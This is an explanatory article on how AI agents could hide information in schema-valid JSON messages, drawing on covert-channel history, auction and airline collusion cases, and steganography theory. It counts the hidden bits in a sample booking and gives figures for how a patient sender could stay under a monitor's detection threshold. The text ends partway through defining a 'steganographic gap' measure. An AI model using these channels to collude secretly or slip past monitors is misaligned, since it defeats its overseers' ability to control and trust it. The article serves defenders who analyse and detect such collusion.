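# Hidden information in schema-constrained messages between AI agents

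## Structured messages between AI agents and what it means to hide something in one

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools such as a search engine or a payment service, reading the results, and exchanging messages with other programs or models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more such agents that decide independently, may hold private information, and interact through messages or by changing a shared environment. Its examples include personal assistants that schedule an appointment between two people and trading agents that negotiate on a market platform. In either case, an agent may know something the other side should not learn, such as the contents of a diary or the highest price its client would pay.

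Agents often talk to each other in free-form prose, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues treat as characteristic of modern multi-agent systems. Language models can handle prose well enough, but ordinary software, such as a booking system or a database, needs to find the date in one known place and the price in another. Engineers therefore have agents write many of their messages in a structured form, usually JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. A tool call, the message a model sends to ask a program to do something, is typically a JSON object containing the details of the request. A strict format also looks safer than prose, since six short fields seem to give a dishonest sender much less room to hide information than a page of text.

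### What a schema checks

A schema is a machine-checkable description of which fields a message has and which values each field may take. Suppose that one agent works for a furniture shop and has read the customer's file, while another works for a delivery company and has no business knowing what the file contains. The shop's agent sends this:

```json
{
  "action": "book_delivery",
  "order": 48213,
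  "van": "B",
  "pickup": "09:40",
  "items": ["lamp", "desk", "chair"],
  "note": "Please ring on arrival."
}
```

The schema might require the action to be a booking or a cancellation, the order number to be a whole number, the van to be A or B, the pickup time to fall within working hours, the items to come from the shop's catalogue, and the note to stay under 80 characters. A program called a validator checks the message against these rules, and would reject one that had no order number or asked for van C. This message passes. It is also true, because the order exists and contains those three items, and van B will come at 09:40.

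Suppose both vans are free at that hour and cost the same, so the task gives the agent no reason to prefer one. If both agents understand van B to mean that the customer is behind on payments, choosing it passes information from the shop's confidential file to the delivery company's agent. The validator can check that "B" is a permitted value, but not why the agent chose it.

A free choice is one that the schema permits and the task does not settle. In the message above, the exact minute of the pickup, the order of the items, the wording of the note and the van are all free choices, and the amount of information they can carry together can be counted in bits. Some of these choices affect only form, since a list of furniture means the same in any order. Picking between the two vans is a semantic choice, which is a free choice between different meanings that serve the task equally well. A stricter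 schema could drop the note and round the pickup to the hour, but dropping the van would take away the decision that the shop wanted its agent to make.

### Lampson's bill

Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run a service, a program owned by someone else, on confidential data and be sure that the service passes none of it to its owner. The data may still get out even if the customer denies the service access to everything it does not need and the service does its job perfectly. Lampson noted that if the service does its job badly, the customer at least has the wrong results as evidence for a complaint, whereas a leak generally leaves no trace.

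Lampson listed the ways he could think of for the service to leak information. It might write to a file in its owner's directory or send the owner a message. It might open and close files in a pattern that another program could detect from the system's file locks. It might also vary its load on the machine, so that a program running alongside could read the signal from changes in performance. This last channel is noisy, but he observed that suitable coding can send information through it reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

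The bill is the route closest to a message between agents. The owner must get a copy of it, and the service can encode data in it. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies Lampson's argument to AI agents and places the secret in the exact amount charged. A customer who knows only roughly what the work should cost would find a charge of 41.37 no more suspicious than one of 41.32.

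Lampson had already considered what amounts to a schema. He wrote that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that reducing it to zero would need more far-reaching measures. He proposed letting the customer determine the bill. The owner publishes a price list, the customer computes the charge from it, and the service may accept or refuse, as with industrial purchase orders. Because the service cannot choose the amount, it cannot use the amount to encode data.

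It depends on the customer being able to work out the right answer. Schroeder de Witt objects that if the billing routine is part of a proprietary program that the customer can neither run nor inspect, the customer can check only that the amount is plausible. The furniture shop is in much the same position. It uses an agent because it does not want to work out every booking itself, and when two bookings are equally good, there is no single right answer to compare with the agent's.

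The vocabulary has changed since 1973. Lampson used "covert channel" only for things not intended to transfer information at all, such as the load on the machine, and he classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel. Millen records in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that researchers later extended "covert" to stored data and timing, and moved legitimate channels under information hiding, where two parties may talk but a censor restricts their subjects. Under Millen's division, agents that exchange permitted messages belong under information hiding. Schroeder de Witt nonetheless treats the bill as a covert channel. In that broader sense, the term covers any way of passing information through something not meant to carry it, such as a bill meant to state a price or a field meant to request a van.

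### The prisoners and the missile silos

Steganography means hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one so that an observer doesn't know it is there. The standard example is the prisoners' problem, posed in 1983 by Gustavus Simmons, a cryptologist at Sandia National Laboratories. In Anderson's retelling in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape, but all their letters pass through the warden, Willy. If Willy sees anything encrypted, he will put them in solitary confinement, so they have to hide the plan in a letter he is content to deliver.

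In Simmons's story, the warden delivers the prisoners' letters because he hopes to deceive one of them with a forgery. The prisoners expect this, so they will only correspond if they can authenticate each other's messages. This requirement comes from the real case behind the story, and it gives the prisoners a place to hide information.

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) reports that in 1978 the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. A second-hand account, ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), describes a sealed unit at each site, with sensors and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. When the Soviets queried it, the unit would return "missile" or "no missile" together with a checksum, and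 more than 100 "missile" answers would show that the Americans had broken the agreement. Some of the background is doubtful. ScienceBlogs reports a reader's objection that the SALT II treaty required no such cut in Minuteman missiles, and suggests that Simmons may have confused them with the later MX.

A schema could hardly be stricter than this one. The report has two possible values, and the facts determine which is correct, so a unit that wants to look honest has no choice about which value to report. The weakness was in the digital signature that proved the report genuine. The Soviets needed a signature that they could verify and the Americans could not forge, and Simmons discovered that such signatures could also carry hidden information. A unit could have used one to reveal the location of its silo.

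Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains the simplest form of the trick. The country where the equipment is located, which he calls the host, holds a decryption key. Before forwarding a transmission, the host decrypts it and confirms that the result is exactly the message it expected. The host believes that the sender has one secret encryption key, but suppose the sender has two, which turn the same message into different ciphertexts that both decrypt to the original. The sender uses one key to signal a hidden 0 and the other to signal a hidden 1. Either ciphertext passes the host's check. The receiver, who knows both keys, encrypts the message again with each and sees which ciphertext matches the one that arrived. This gives the receiver one hidden bit, even though the message itself contains nothing extra, as the host confirmed.

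This version has a cost for the prisoners, or the Soviets. In Simmons's example a genuine message is a 48-bit number followed by 16 zeros, so a forger who picks a 64-bit ciphertext at random produces an acceptable one with probability

2⁴⁸ / 2⁶⁴ = 1/65,536.

Once every message has two acceptable ciphertexts, the probability that a forged message is accepted doubles to 1/32,768, because the hidden bit uses one of the 16 bits that protected against forgery. Simmons later showed that certain digital signature schemes leave bits unused, which a sender can fill without weakening that protection.

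In his later history, he generalizes from the case: whenever designers add redundant information to a message for an open purpose, such as a signature or error correction, someone may be able to turn it into a hidden channel. Messages between agents often include such information in reference numbers, timestamps and signatures. An inspection of only the fields with obvious content could miss a channel hidden there, as it would have in the missile reports.

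None of this establishes how often anyone exploits such channels. The missile plan never went ahead, because of its cost, and ScienceBlogs reports that the National Security Agency thought the flaw was real in theory but easy to prevent in practice. Millen says that the question of whether any malicious party had tried to use covert channels went unanswered for years, until Bob Morris replied only "Yes" at a workshop, which is weak evidence. For AI agents, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe their stance as anticipatory, in that they set out to characterise threats that multi-agent systems make possible but that few people have yet observed in practice.

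### Encryption, side channels and open channels

Encryption protects a message's content but doesn't hide that the message exists. Anderson notes that this is often too little protection for the people involved, since encrypted traffic between a soldier and a hostile government is incriminating whatever its content. An encrypted string in the delivery note would also stand out, and the shop could forbid it. But a sender can easily encrypt a secret first and then hide the result.

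A side channel leaks information that nobody set out to send. An eavesdropper who cannot read a message may still learn something from its length, or from the time an agent took to write it. The same physical effect can be either a side channel or a covert channel. For example, a program's load on the machine, which Lampson described, is a side channel if an outsider merely observes it, but a covert channel if the program varies it on purpose. The difference matters to a defender because a deliberate sender can choose what to leak. Schroeder de Witt builds his argument on this point, since a sender who can leak only one bit can use it to reveal the most damaging fact in the file.

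Agents may also communicate without permission but without disguise. For example, the shop's agent and the delivery company's agent might leave each other notes in plain English on a message board that neither firm had approved, where anyone who found the board could read them. A defender deals with an open channel like this by finding it and cutting off access. Hidden signals in permitted messages are a different problem, because the defender already has every message and wants the traffic to continue. Secret collusion, meaning coordination that agents conceal from their overseers, can use either kind of channel. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that such collusion may be indistinguishable from harmless interaction even when an overseer sees all the communication.

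### What a hidden channel needs

A sender can hide information in a message only if it has some choice in what to write. If the task and the rules together determine every character, the receiver learns nothing from the message beyond what the task required. Lampson's purchase order works on this principle.

To read the secret, the receiver needs a code, shared with the sender, that maps secrets to messages. Without it, the receiver sees "van B" only as a request for a van. Simmons's receiver had both encryption keys, and Anderson likewise assumes that the warden knows the general method and that only a secret key protects the prisoners. AI agents may need less preparation. Schroeder de Witt argues that they can rely on common knowledge about the world to settle which fact is worth leaking, and that they don't need a shared secret key if the channel offers enough variety.

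The signal must also get past the monitor, the person or program that inspects messages and may block or change them. Anderson distinguishes passive wardens, who watch the traffic and raise an alarm, from active wardens, who try to remove whatever a message might hide. Postal censors in the United States acted as active wardens during the Second World War. They shifted the hands of mailed watches, deleted the X's in lovers' letters and rephrased telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" An active warden can destroy a signal without knowing it was there but, as the telegram suggests, may also alter a distinction that matters to the correspondents.

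A hidden channel needs all three of these conditions, so removing the free choice, the shared code or the signal's safe passage past the monitor is enough to stop it. A defender has to work out which of these it can remove while still letting the agents do their work.

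## How many bits a permitted field can carry

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the furniture shop's agent can send either of two vans, its choice can convey the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether the customer is behind on payments. A choice among four equally good vans can convey two answers, because two questions have four possible pairs of answers, and a choice among eight can convey three. In general, a choice among M equally acceptable options carries at most log₂ M bits, where log₂ M is the number of times 1 has to double to reach M.

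A receiver who sees one of M possible messages can draw at most M different conclusions from it, and k yes-or-no questions have 2ᵏ possible sets of answers, so a message can carry at most log₂ M bits. The sender reaches this limit only by using all the options equally often. If one customer in ten is behind on payments and the shop's agent books van B for those customers and van A for the rest, the delivery company's agent learns 0.47 bits per booking on average, because it usually sees van A and learns little it would not have guessed.

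### What counts as a free choice

For a given job, M is the number of messages that the schema accepts, that are true, and that serve the task as well as any other. If M is greater than one, the sender can choose freely among them.

In *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, Tailor (2026) proposes a protocol in which a small program checks every message before other agents receive it, and uses a similar count to work out how much a message that passes can still leak. If colluding agents can choose freely among M valid plans, use them equally often and almost never misread them, the choice leaks log₂ M bits. A narrower format does not reduce this leak as long as the agents can still choose among the plans.

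The schema sets only an upper limit on M, because the job may rule out some of the values the schema permits. If the schema lists two vans but van A is in for repair, the agent has no choice and the field carries no hidden information. A price field may allow thousands of values, but the agent still has no choice if a price list fixes the amount, as in Lampson's purchase order.

"Equally acceptable" is also a matter of degree. A shop that pays 30 cents too much for a delivery probably wouldn't notice or care. A sender willing to impose small losses has more options than one that always picks the cheapest delivery, so anyone counting the options has to decide how much loss is acceptable for the task.

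### Values, order, digits and wording

A value choice is a choice among the entries a field allows, such as two vans or four carriers. Some value choices change what happens, while others are only different names for the same thing. Tailor gives the example of a planning assistant that must name a tool, a priority and a decision. A lax checker accepts either of two names for the tool and allows the three keys in any order. The two names give 1 bit and the six orders give 2.58, so the assistant can send 3.58 hidden bits without changing the plan.

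Order carries more than one might expect. An agent listing eight items can put any of the eight first, any of the remaining seven second, and so on, which gives

8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320 orders, or 15.30 bits.

The order of a three-item list can carry only 2.58 bits, and the order of a 20-item list can carry 61. If two items in a list of eight are identical chairs, swapping them changes nothing, so the order carries exactly one bit less. These figures also assume that the order doesn't matter to the task. If a driver loads a van in the order of the list, the agent may have much less freedom to choose the order, or none.

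When a number has more digits than the task needs, the sender can choose the extra digits freely. Each spare decimal digit has ten possible values and can carry 3.32 bits. If a delivery company only needs the hour of a 09:40 pickup, the minutes can carry up to 5.91 bits. If honest agents always give times in multiples of five minutes, only 12 values are plausible and the maximum falls to 3.58 bits. The last digits of Lampson's bill could be chosen freely in the same way.

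Bits hidden in phrasing are the hardest to count. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, lists word choice, contractions and the active or passive voice among the ways an agent can hide data in text. Metere also gives an upper limit of 6n bits for n characters of base64, which represents arbitrary data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. An 80-character note could therefore carry 480 bits, but it would be gibberish. A readable note with five places where either of two words would do carries 5 bits. The capacity of a note that looks normal lies between these figures and depends on how many different notes one would accept as normal.

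A sender can also hide information in the length or timing of a message, or in whether it sends one at all, none of which an ordinary schema controls. If the receiver can reliably tell 16 delays apart, timing adds 4 bits. Length adds capacity only when the sender can vary it independently of the wording, for instance with extra spaces. Metere concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

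### Counting one delivery message

Suppose the shop's agent now has four carriers to choose from, all equally good, and sends this booking:

```json
{
  "carrier": "Northway",
  "cost": 184.37,
  "items": ["lamp", "desk", "chair", "shelf",
            "rug", "stool", "mirror", "bench"],
  "gate_code": null,
  "company": "",
  "note": "Please call on arrival and leave big parcels near the back door."
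}
```

The shop keeps its accounts in whole units, so the cents don't matter to it. The customer has no gate code or company name, and the schema lets the agent write each missing value as null or an empty string. In the note, the agent could just as well write "kindly" for "please", "ring" for "call", "large" for "big", "by" for "near", and "rear" for "back".

| Free choice | Equally acceptable options | Bits |
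|---|---:|---:|
| Carrier | 4 | 2.00 |
| Cents in the cost | 100 | 6.64 |
| Order of the six keys | 720 | 9.49 |
| Order of the eight items | 40,320 | 15.30 |
| Null or empty, in two fields | 4 | 2.00 |
| Two possible words in five places | 32 | 5.00 |
| **Total** | **about 1.49 trillion** | **40.4** |

Multiplying the number of options in each field gives about 1.49 trillion different messages that would pass the validator and serve the shop equally well. The bits from each field add up to 40.4 per booking. A 12-digit account number needs 39.9 bits, so a single booking could carry one. Four bookings could carry a 128-bit encryption key, and 100 could carry about 500 characters of plain text. Tailor proves that if each message in a conversation can leak at most a certain number of bits given everything that came before, the whole conversation leaks at most the sum of those limits.

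The two orderings make up more than 60% of the total, although neither affects the delivery. The carrier, the only choice that does, contributes 2 bits.

Adding the bits assumes that the choices are independent, so that every combination is acceptable, but some combinations may not be. If each carrier quotes its own price to the cent, choosing a carrier also fixes the cents, and the total falls to 33.8 bits. Two words in the note might also sound right only as a pair. Such dependence can only reduce the number of acceptable messages, so the sum remains an upper limit.

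The count also holds only if the receiver sees the message exactly as the sender wrote it. Software often parses a JSON message and writes out a new one, and if it sorts the keys alphabetically, the 9.49 bits carried by their order are lost. A program designed to give every message one fixed form could remove much more. The total also does not reflect the risk of suspicion, since an agent that used all 40 bits might produce messages that honest agents rarely send.

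### When the receiver sometimes misreads

A hidden signal can still carry information if the receiver gets it wrong now and then. Suppose the sender picks one of K equally likely secrets and the receiver guesses wrongly with probability e. If the wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other secrets, each message carries

log₂ K − H(e) − e log₂(K − 1) bits,

where H is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about an event that happens with probability e:

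H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

The formula is log₂ K, the number of bits a perfect reading would reveal, minus the uncertainty that remains after the guess. The receiver does not know whether the guess is right, which subtracts H(e) bits. In the fraction e of cases where the guess is wrong, any of the other K − 1 secrets could be the true one, which adds up to log₂(K − 1) bits of uncertainty per wrong guess.

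With four secrets and 95% accuracy, the calculation is

2 − 0.286 − 0.05 × 1.585 = 1.63 bits.

At 80% accuracy, each message carries 0.96 bits, so an error rate of one in five removes more than half the capacity. At 25%, the accuracy of blind guessing, it carries nothing. If the errors are uneven, for example because the receiver confuses only two of the four secrets, a message carries more than the formula gives for the same accuracy, since a guess then narrows down the alternatives. To transfer information reliably at 1.63 bits per message, the agents would have to spread a longer secret over many messages and add some redundancy, as Lampson proposed for noisy channels.

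Errors can arise even when nobody alters the messages. Suppose that for one order in ten, the shop's records determine which of two vans must go, and the delivery company's agent cannot tell these orders from the others. On those orders the van matches the intended signal only half the time, so the receiver is wrong about 5% of all orders. The choice of van then carries 0.71 bits instead of 1.

Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a leak. A receiver that is right 95% of the time learns 0.71 bits when there are two possible secrets and 1.63 when there are four. Tailor reports decoder advantage, which is accuracy minus the accuracy of the best guess without the messages. In this example, the advantage is 45 percentage points for two secrets and 70 for four. Metere instead estimates mutual information, the number of bits that the recovered data reveal about the hidden data, and corrects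 the estimate because small samples tend to inflate it.

### Market numbers at the end of a bid

Bidders in a government auction used spare digits this way long before AI agents could. Between August 1996 and January 1997, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, auctioned 1,479 licences for mobile phone services, three in each of 493 numbered markets. Bidders typed their offers in whole dollars, and after each round the FCC published every bid with the bidder's name. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how some bidders used the last three digits of a bid to identify a market by its number.

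In one example, USWest and McLeod both wanted a licence for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. McLeod was also the highest bidder in Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000. After several rounds of competition over Rochester, USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, using the last three digits to show McLeod that the bid was a response to Rochester. McLeod had to pay $345,000 to take Waterloo back. After McLeod bid on Rochester once more, USWest bid $62,378 in another of McLeod's markets and then won Rochester.

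Three free digits in a bid have 1,000 possible values and carry 9.97 bits, just over the 8.95 needed to name one of 493 markets. Since many bids ran into the millions, changing the last three digits cost almost nothing.

The digits were useful because a bid on its own was ambiguous. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp* (1998) lists several reasons why a company might bid on a licence: it wants the licence, its plans have changed, it needs to stay active under the auction rules, or it is punishing a rival. The case alleges that Omnipoint made its purpose clear by adding market numbers to its bids, and that it used them to reach an agreement with a competitor.

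Everyone could see these signals. During the auction, the bidder High Plains complained to the FCC that its rival Mercury had ended its bids with 264 and 013, the numbers for Lubbock and Amarillo, Texas. In October 1997, the FCC proposed a $650,000 penalty in its notice *MERCURY PCS II, LLC*.

Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids and found 37 episodes of signalling they considered clear. Only six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly. Market numbers appeared in 23 of the episodes, and in 12 of these the signaller soon won the licence it wanted. In the other 14, bidders retaliated in a rival's market without adding a number, and seven of those attempts succeeded. The success rates are almost the same, which suggests that the choice of market was often enough to convey the message without the digits. But the numbers are small, and Cramton and Schwartz left out doubtful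 cases. They also stress that their evidence is circumstantial and can't prove what any bidder intended.

The effect on prices is uncertain too. Cramton and Schwartz's two statistical estimates put the government's loss on licences that bidders won after signalling at $17.5 million and $12.3 million, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. But on the two groups of licences open to all bidders, the six signallers paid $2.52 per person living in the market, while the others paid $4.34. Adjusting for differences between markets and for Sprint, which had paid unusually high prices, narrowed the gap to about $3.06 against $4.41. Cramton and Schwartz suspect that the threat of retaliation kept competitors away from some licences without anyone having to signal.

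### What happened when the FCC removed the digits

The Department of Justice's proposed settlement with Omnipoint barred the company from including in a price any number or code that identified a licence. The FCC changed the bidding form. From its sixteenth auction on, bidders picked an amount from a menu instead of typing one (Bajari and Yeo, 2008, *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*).

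In two later auctions the menu had nine amounts, which could still carry 3.17 bits per bid. Three bids could in principle name any of the 493 markets. But the amounts rose in steps of roughly 10%, so they were no longer equally acceptable, and a bidder who used them as a code would have had to offer far more than necessary.

Bajari and Yeo found that only 1.1% and 1.5% of bids exceeded the minimum in two auctions where bidders chose amounts from a menu, compared with 48.7% in a 1995–96 auction where bidders typed their own. They warn that this doesn't prove the menu was responsible, because the earlier auction also had more bidders, many of them small, and no minimum opening bids. Cramton and Schwartz found the market numbers in a different auction from the 1995–96 one.

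The menu still let bidders choose which licences to bid on, and that choice could carry a warning. In 2006, a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid T-Mobile for Hawaii, where T-Mobile had long been the highest bidder. T-Mobile immediately bid again for Hawaii and also bid for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had held the high bid for more than 50 rounds and T-Mobile had never bid. Cavalier regained the high bid for Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again. Bajari and Yeo treat this as an example of retaliation, though the bids alone can't establish T-Mobile's motive.

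For its large auction in 2008, the FCC also hid the bidders' names until the end, which made it harder to know whom to punish. Bajari and Yeo counted 17 episodes of apparent retaliation in that auction by their strictest definition, down from 38 in 2006. Again, the rule change may not explain the drop, since the licences and the bidders had also changed.

### Dates and footnotes in an airline database

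Airlines could signal to each other through a shared database of fares. The Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which the major US airlines owned, collected fares from nearly every domestic airline and distributed them to the airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. Each record had a fare code, a price and conditions. An airline could attach up to two footnotes, which might give the first or last date customers could buy a ticket at that fare. Each footnote had a short identifying label, such as "A" or "32".

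In *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), the Department of Justice alleged that eight airlines had used these fields to negotiate price increases, and said it had identified more than 50 agreements. An airline would file a higher fare with a future sale date. Competitors that wanted a different increase filed their own proposals, and the airlines kept postponing the date until they agreed. Because no customer could yet buy the higher fare, the airline risked no sales while it waited for its competitors to respond.

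In April 1989, American Airlines used several fields together in responding to Delta. American had offered discounts on a few daily flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta had responded by offering them on all its flights. American matched Delta, but gave its discounts a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed a version that would begin later and apply to only two flights. It then filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, both important Delta hubs, with the same last ticket date and footnote label as on the Chicago route.

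According to the government, American was offering to withdraw its Atlanta discounts if Delta limited its Chicago discounts. A Delta employee noticed the matching prices and footnotes and called the Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta restricted its discounts to two flights, and American then withdrew the Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. The government calculated that the agreement raised the price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago by up to $138 for many travellers.

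The footnote label conveyed a message only through the match between two records on different routes, so someone checking either record alone would have found an ordinary footnote. Travel agents could not see the connection either, since their systems showed one route at a time and left the labels out. The airlines had software that sorted all the changes and found the patterns.

The dates had an honest use, but customers could hardly rely on them. The Department of Justice found that ticket dates were wrong 54% of the time, and that in 28% of cases a fare stayed on sale at least 15 days after its supposed last date. Airlines did not have to keep to a date, so they could change it freely to send a new message.

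The settlement restricted each field separately:

| Field | What the government said airlines used it for | New restriction |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket date | Proposing future increases | Complete ban |
| Last ticket date | Proposing an end to discounts | Allowed mainly for advertised sales and for matching a competitor's sale |
| Footnote label | Linking fares on different routes | No empty footnotes, and no two labels for identical footnotes |
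| Fare code | Addressing a particular competitor | Only the fare class and the conditions of sale or travel |

The rule on footnote labels stops airlines from choosing among different names for the same thing. The ban on first ticket dates goes further, because it removes a field that might have been useful to customers. The government justified that loss by showing how unreliable the dates were. The settlement also barred the airlines from replacing these fields with other codes and from filing fares solely to communicate their plans.

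It is unclear how well the settlement worked. The government's economic expert estimated that a single agreement had cost passengers at least $11 million in 29 of the roughly 400 markets it affected, but that figure describes the alleged harm before the settlement. The department predicted that coordination would become much more difficult, but did not claim that it would stop. Airlines could still see and respond to each other's current fares. But an airline that wanted to threaten a competitor with a low fare now had to put that fare on sale, so customers could buy it.

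## When a hidden signal can be told from an honest message

The count of 40.4 bits for the furniture booking measures capacity but not the risk of suspicion, which depends on how closely the sender's messages resemble honest ones. A monitor that has read thousands of honest bookings can estimate how often each van, phrase and order of items turns up, and compare a suspect's bookings with those rates. The cover distribution is researchers' term for how often an honest sender would produce each possible message.

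### Two definitions of concealment

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the monitor's job as a choice between two explanations. Either the sender is honest and its messages follow the cover distribution C, or it is hiding something and they follow another distribution, S. Cachin measures how far apart the two are by their relative entropy:

D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log₂ [C(x) / S(x)].

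The sum runs over every possible message x. C(x) is the probability that an honest sender writes x, and S(x) is the probability that a sender with a secret does. The logarithm is the evidence of honesty from one message, in bits, where one bit means that an honest sender was twice as likely to write it. Relative entropy is the average of this evidence when the sender is honest. If it is zero, the two distributions are identical and no monitor can use the messages to do better than guessing, however much computing power it has.

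Real monitors have limited computing power, so a scheme can be safe in practice without meeting that standard. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, therefore define concealment through a game. The warden first draws as many honest messages as it likes. It then gets messages from a second source, which either is honest or hides text that the warden itself has chosen, and has to say which. The warden's advantage is

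| Pr(alarm when the source hides something) − Pr(alarm when the source is honest) |.

A scheme is secret if no warden with limited time and queries can gain more than a negligible advantage. Hopper and colleagues prove that such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography also assumes that one-way functions exist.

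In their proof, the sender needs only a way to draw honest messages, not knowledge of the cover distribution. From those messages, it picks one that encodes the right bit under a secret key. The proof assumes a perfect source that can produce independent messages and return to an earlier point in the conversation. They caution that a person may not be able to do this. A program that can run a language model repeatedly from the same prompt comes much closer.

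### A choice that honest agents make one time in ten

Suppose honest agents book van A 90% of the time and van B 10% of the time. A sender that wants perfect concealment has to keep to those proportions. The receiver can't learn more from a booking than the entropy of the choice, which is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

This holds for any code because perfect concealment requires S to equal C. The hidden messages then have the same entropy as the honest ones, and no receiver can extract more bits than that entropy. If nobody were watching, the choice between two vans could carry a full bit, so perfect concealment reduces the sender's capacity by more than half.

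Matching the overall proportions is necessary but may not be enough. An agent that books van B for the one customer in ten who is behind on payments matches the honest share exactly, but a monitor with the payment records would see that van B always goes to customers who are behind. The cover distribution has to account for everything else the monitor can see, including earlier messages, which is why Hopper and colleagues define theirs for a given history. A sender can remove the link with the payment records by encrypting its secret before choosing the van.

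Now suppose the sender wants the full bit and books both vans equally often. Each booking of van B is five times as likely to come from this sender as from an honest one, which gives the monitor 2.32 bits of evidence against it. Each booking of van A gives 0.85 bits in its favour. On average, the monitor gains

0.5 × 2.32 − 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.74 bits per message.

This is the relative entropy with C and S swapped. Cachin's order gives 0.53 bits, which is the average evidence of honesty when the sender is honest. The two numbers differ, but if either were zero, the other would be too.

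After 20 messages the monitor has about 15 bits of evidence, so the bookings are some 27,000 times as likely under the hidden code as under honest behaviour. This falls short of proof, because a monitor that had thought one agent in a million was hiding something should now put the probability at about 3%. The monitor could still do well with a simple rule that raises the alarm when van B appears seven or more times in 20 bookings. The rule would accuse 0.2% of honest agents and catch 94% of these senders, an advantage of 0.94 in the warden's game.

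A more patient sender does much better. The following table shows what happens if it sends a 12-digit account number (39.9 bits) by choosing van B slightly more often than honest agents do.

| Share of bookings with van B | Most hidden bits per message | Messages needed, at least | Average evidence against the sender by the end |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% (the honest share) | 0.47 | 85 | 0 bits |
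| 15% | 0.61 | 66 | 1.2 bits |
| 20% | 0.72 | 56 | 3.6 bits |
| 30% | 0.88 | 46 | 10.2 bits |
| 50% | 1.00 | 40 | 29.5 bits |

A small departure from honest behaviour produces little evidence, because the evidence grows roughly with the square of the departure's size. A sender that uses van B 15% of the time needs 19 fewer messages than it would with perfect concealment, and gives away just over one bit of evidence. A monitor that raised the alarm at 14 uses of van B in those 66 messages would wrongly flag one honest agent in 200 and catch only one dishonest agent in nine. If the sender carried on at the same rate, the evidence would reach 15 bits after about 850 messages.

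Hopper and colleagues' general method hides fewer bits per booking than these limits allow. It requires every possible block of traffic to have a probability below one half, but a booking for van A has a probability of 90%. The sender would have to treat seven bookings as one block, since the probability that all seven are for van A is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. That block would carry at most one hidden bit, although the entropy of seven bookings is 3.3 bits.

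### Fields that honest software always fills the same way

The order of the six JSON keys accounted for 9.49 of the 40.4 bits. But most software writes keys in the order its template lists them. If honest bookings always have the same key order, that order has zero entropy, and no information hidden in it can be perfectly undetectable. A single booking with rearranged keys would expose the sender, unless something innocent, such as a software update, could also have rearranged them.

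The same reasoning applies to the rest of the booking. Suppose honest agents always write null for a missing value and list the items in the order the customer bought them. In the note, they use the commoner of the two words 90% of the time at each of the five places. If they spread their bookings evenly over the four carriers and the cents evenly over all 100 values, the most that a sender can hide perfectly is

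2 + 6.64 + 5 × 0.47 = 11.0 bits.

The schema hasn't changed, and the validator would still accept the same bookings, but the two orderings can no longer carry hidden information. The choice of carrier still hides its full 2 bits, because honest agents have no usual carrier and a sender's choice doesn't stand out. Random variation in honest messages therefore makes dishonest ones harder to detect, as when an operator's agents reword the same note for no particular reason.

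### The missing record of honest messages

These calculations all assume that the monitor knows the cover distribution, but nobody knows it for a language model's messages. Hopper and colleagues had already noted that nobody has characterised the full distribution of many channels. The warden in their model can draw honest messages at will, but a real monitor has to find some and know that they are honest.

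*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) argues that collecting innocent samples of a model's reasoning (the text it writes before it answers) is circular, because one would first have to identify the reasoning that hides something. Normal reasoning also varies a great deal between models and training methods, so a sample from one model may be a poor guide to another. Many researchers resort to checking whether a text looks odd, but this is unreliable because hidden content can look ordinary and training sometimes leaves a model with odd phrasing that carries no hidden meaning.

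The objection is weaker for a field with two permitted values, because the monitor can count how often each is used. Even then, it needs a lot of honest traffic. After 100 honest bookings, it would know the share of van B only to within about six percentage points either way, and the 15% share of the sender who was signalling would fall inside that margin. The count also goes out of date as soon as the shop moves to a new model. And if the agent has been sending signals since its first day, the monitor can't learn what honest behaviour looks like from that agent's records.

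### Comparing the receiver with a reader who lacks the code

Anwar and colleagues propose examining how a message helps its receiver instead of using the cover distribution. Agents hide information because somebody can use it, so a message with hidden information should help a receiver that has the code more than it helps an equally capable reader that doesn't. Anwar and colleagues call the second reader the sentinel. It is a model the defender trusts, and it gets the same message and task as the receiver.

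The defender chooses a task with known answers and a way of scoring them, such as the percentage correct. It then measures how much the message improves each reader's score:

I(receiver) = score with the message − score without it,

and the same for the sentinel. The steganographic gap is the difference,

Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel),

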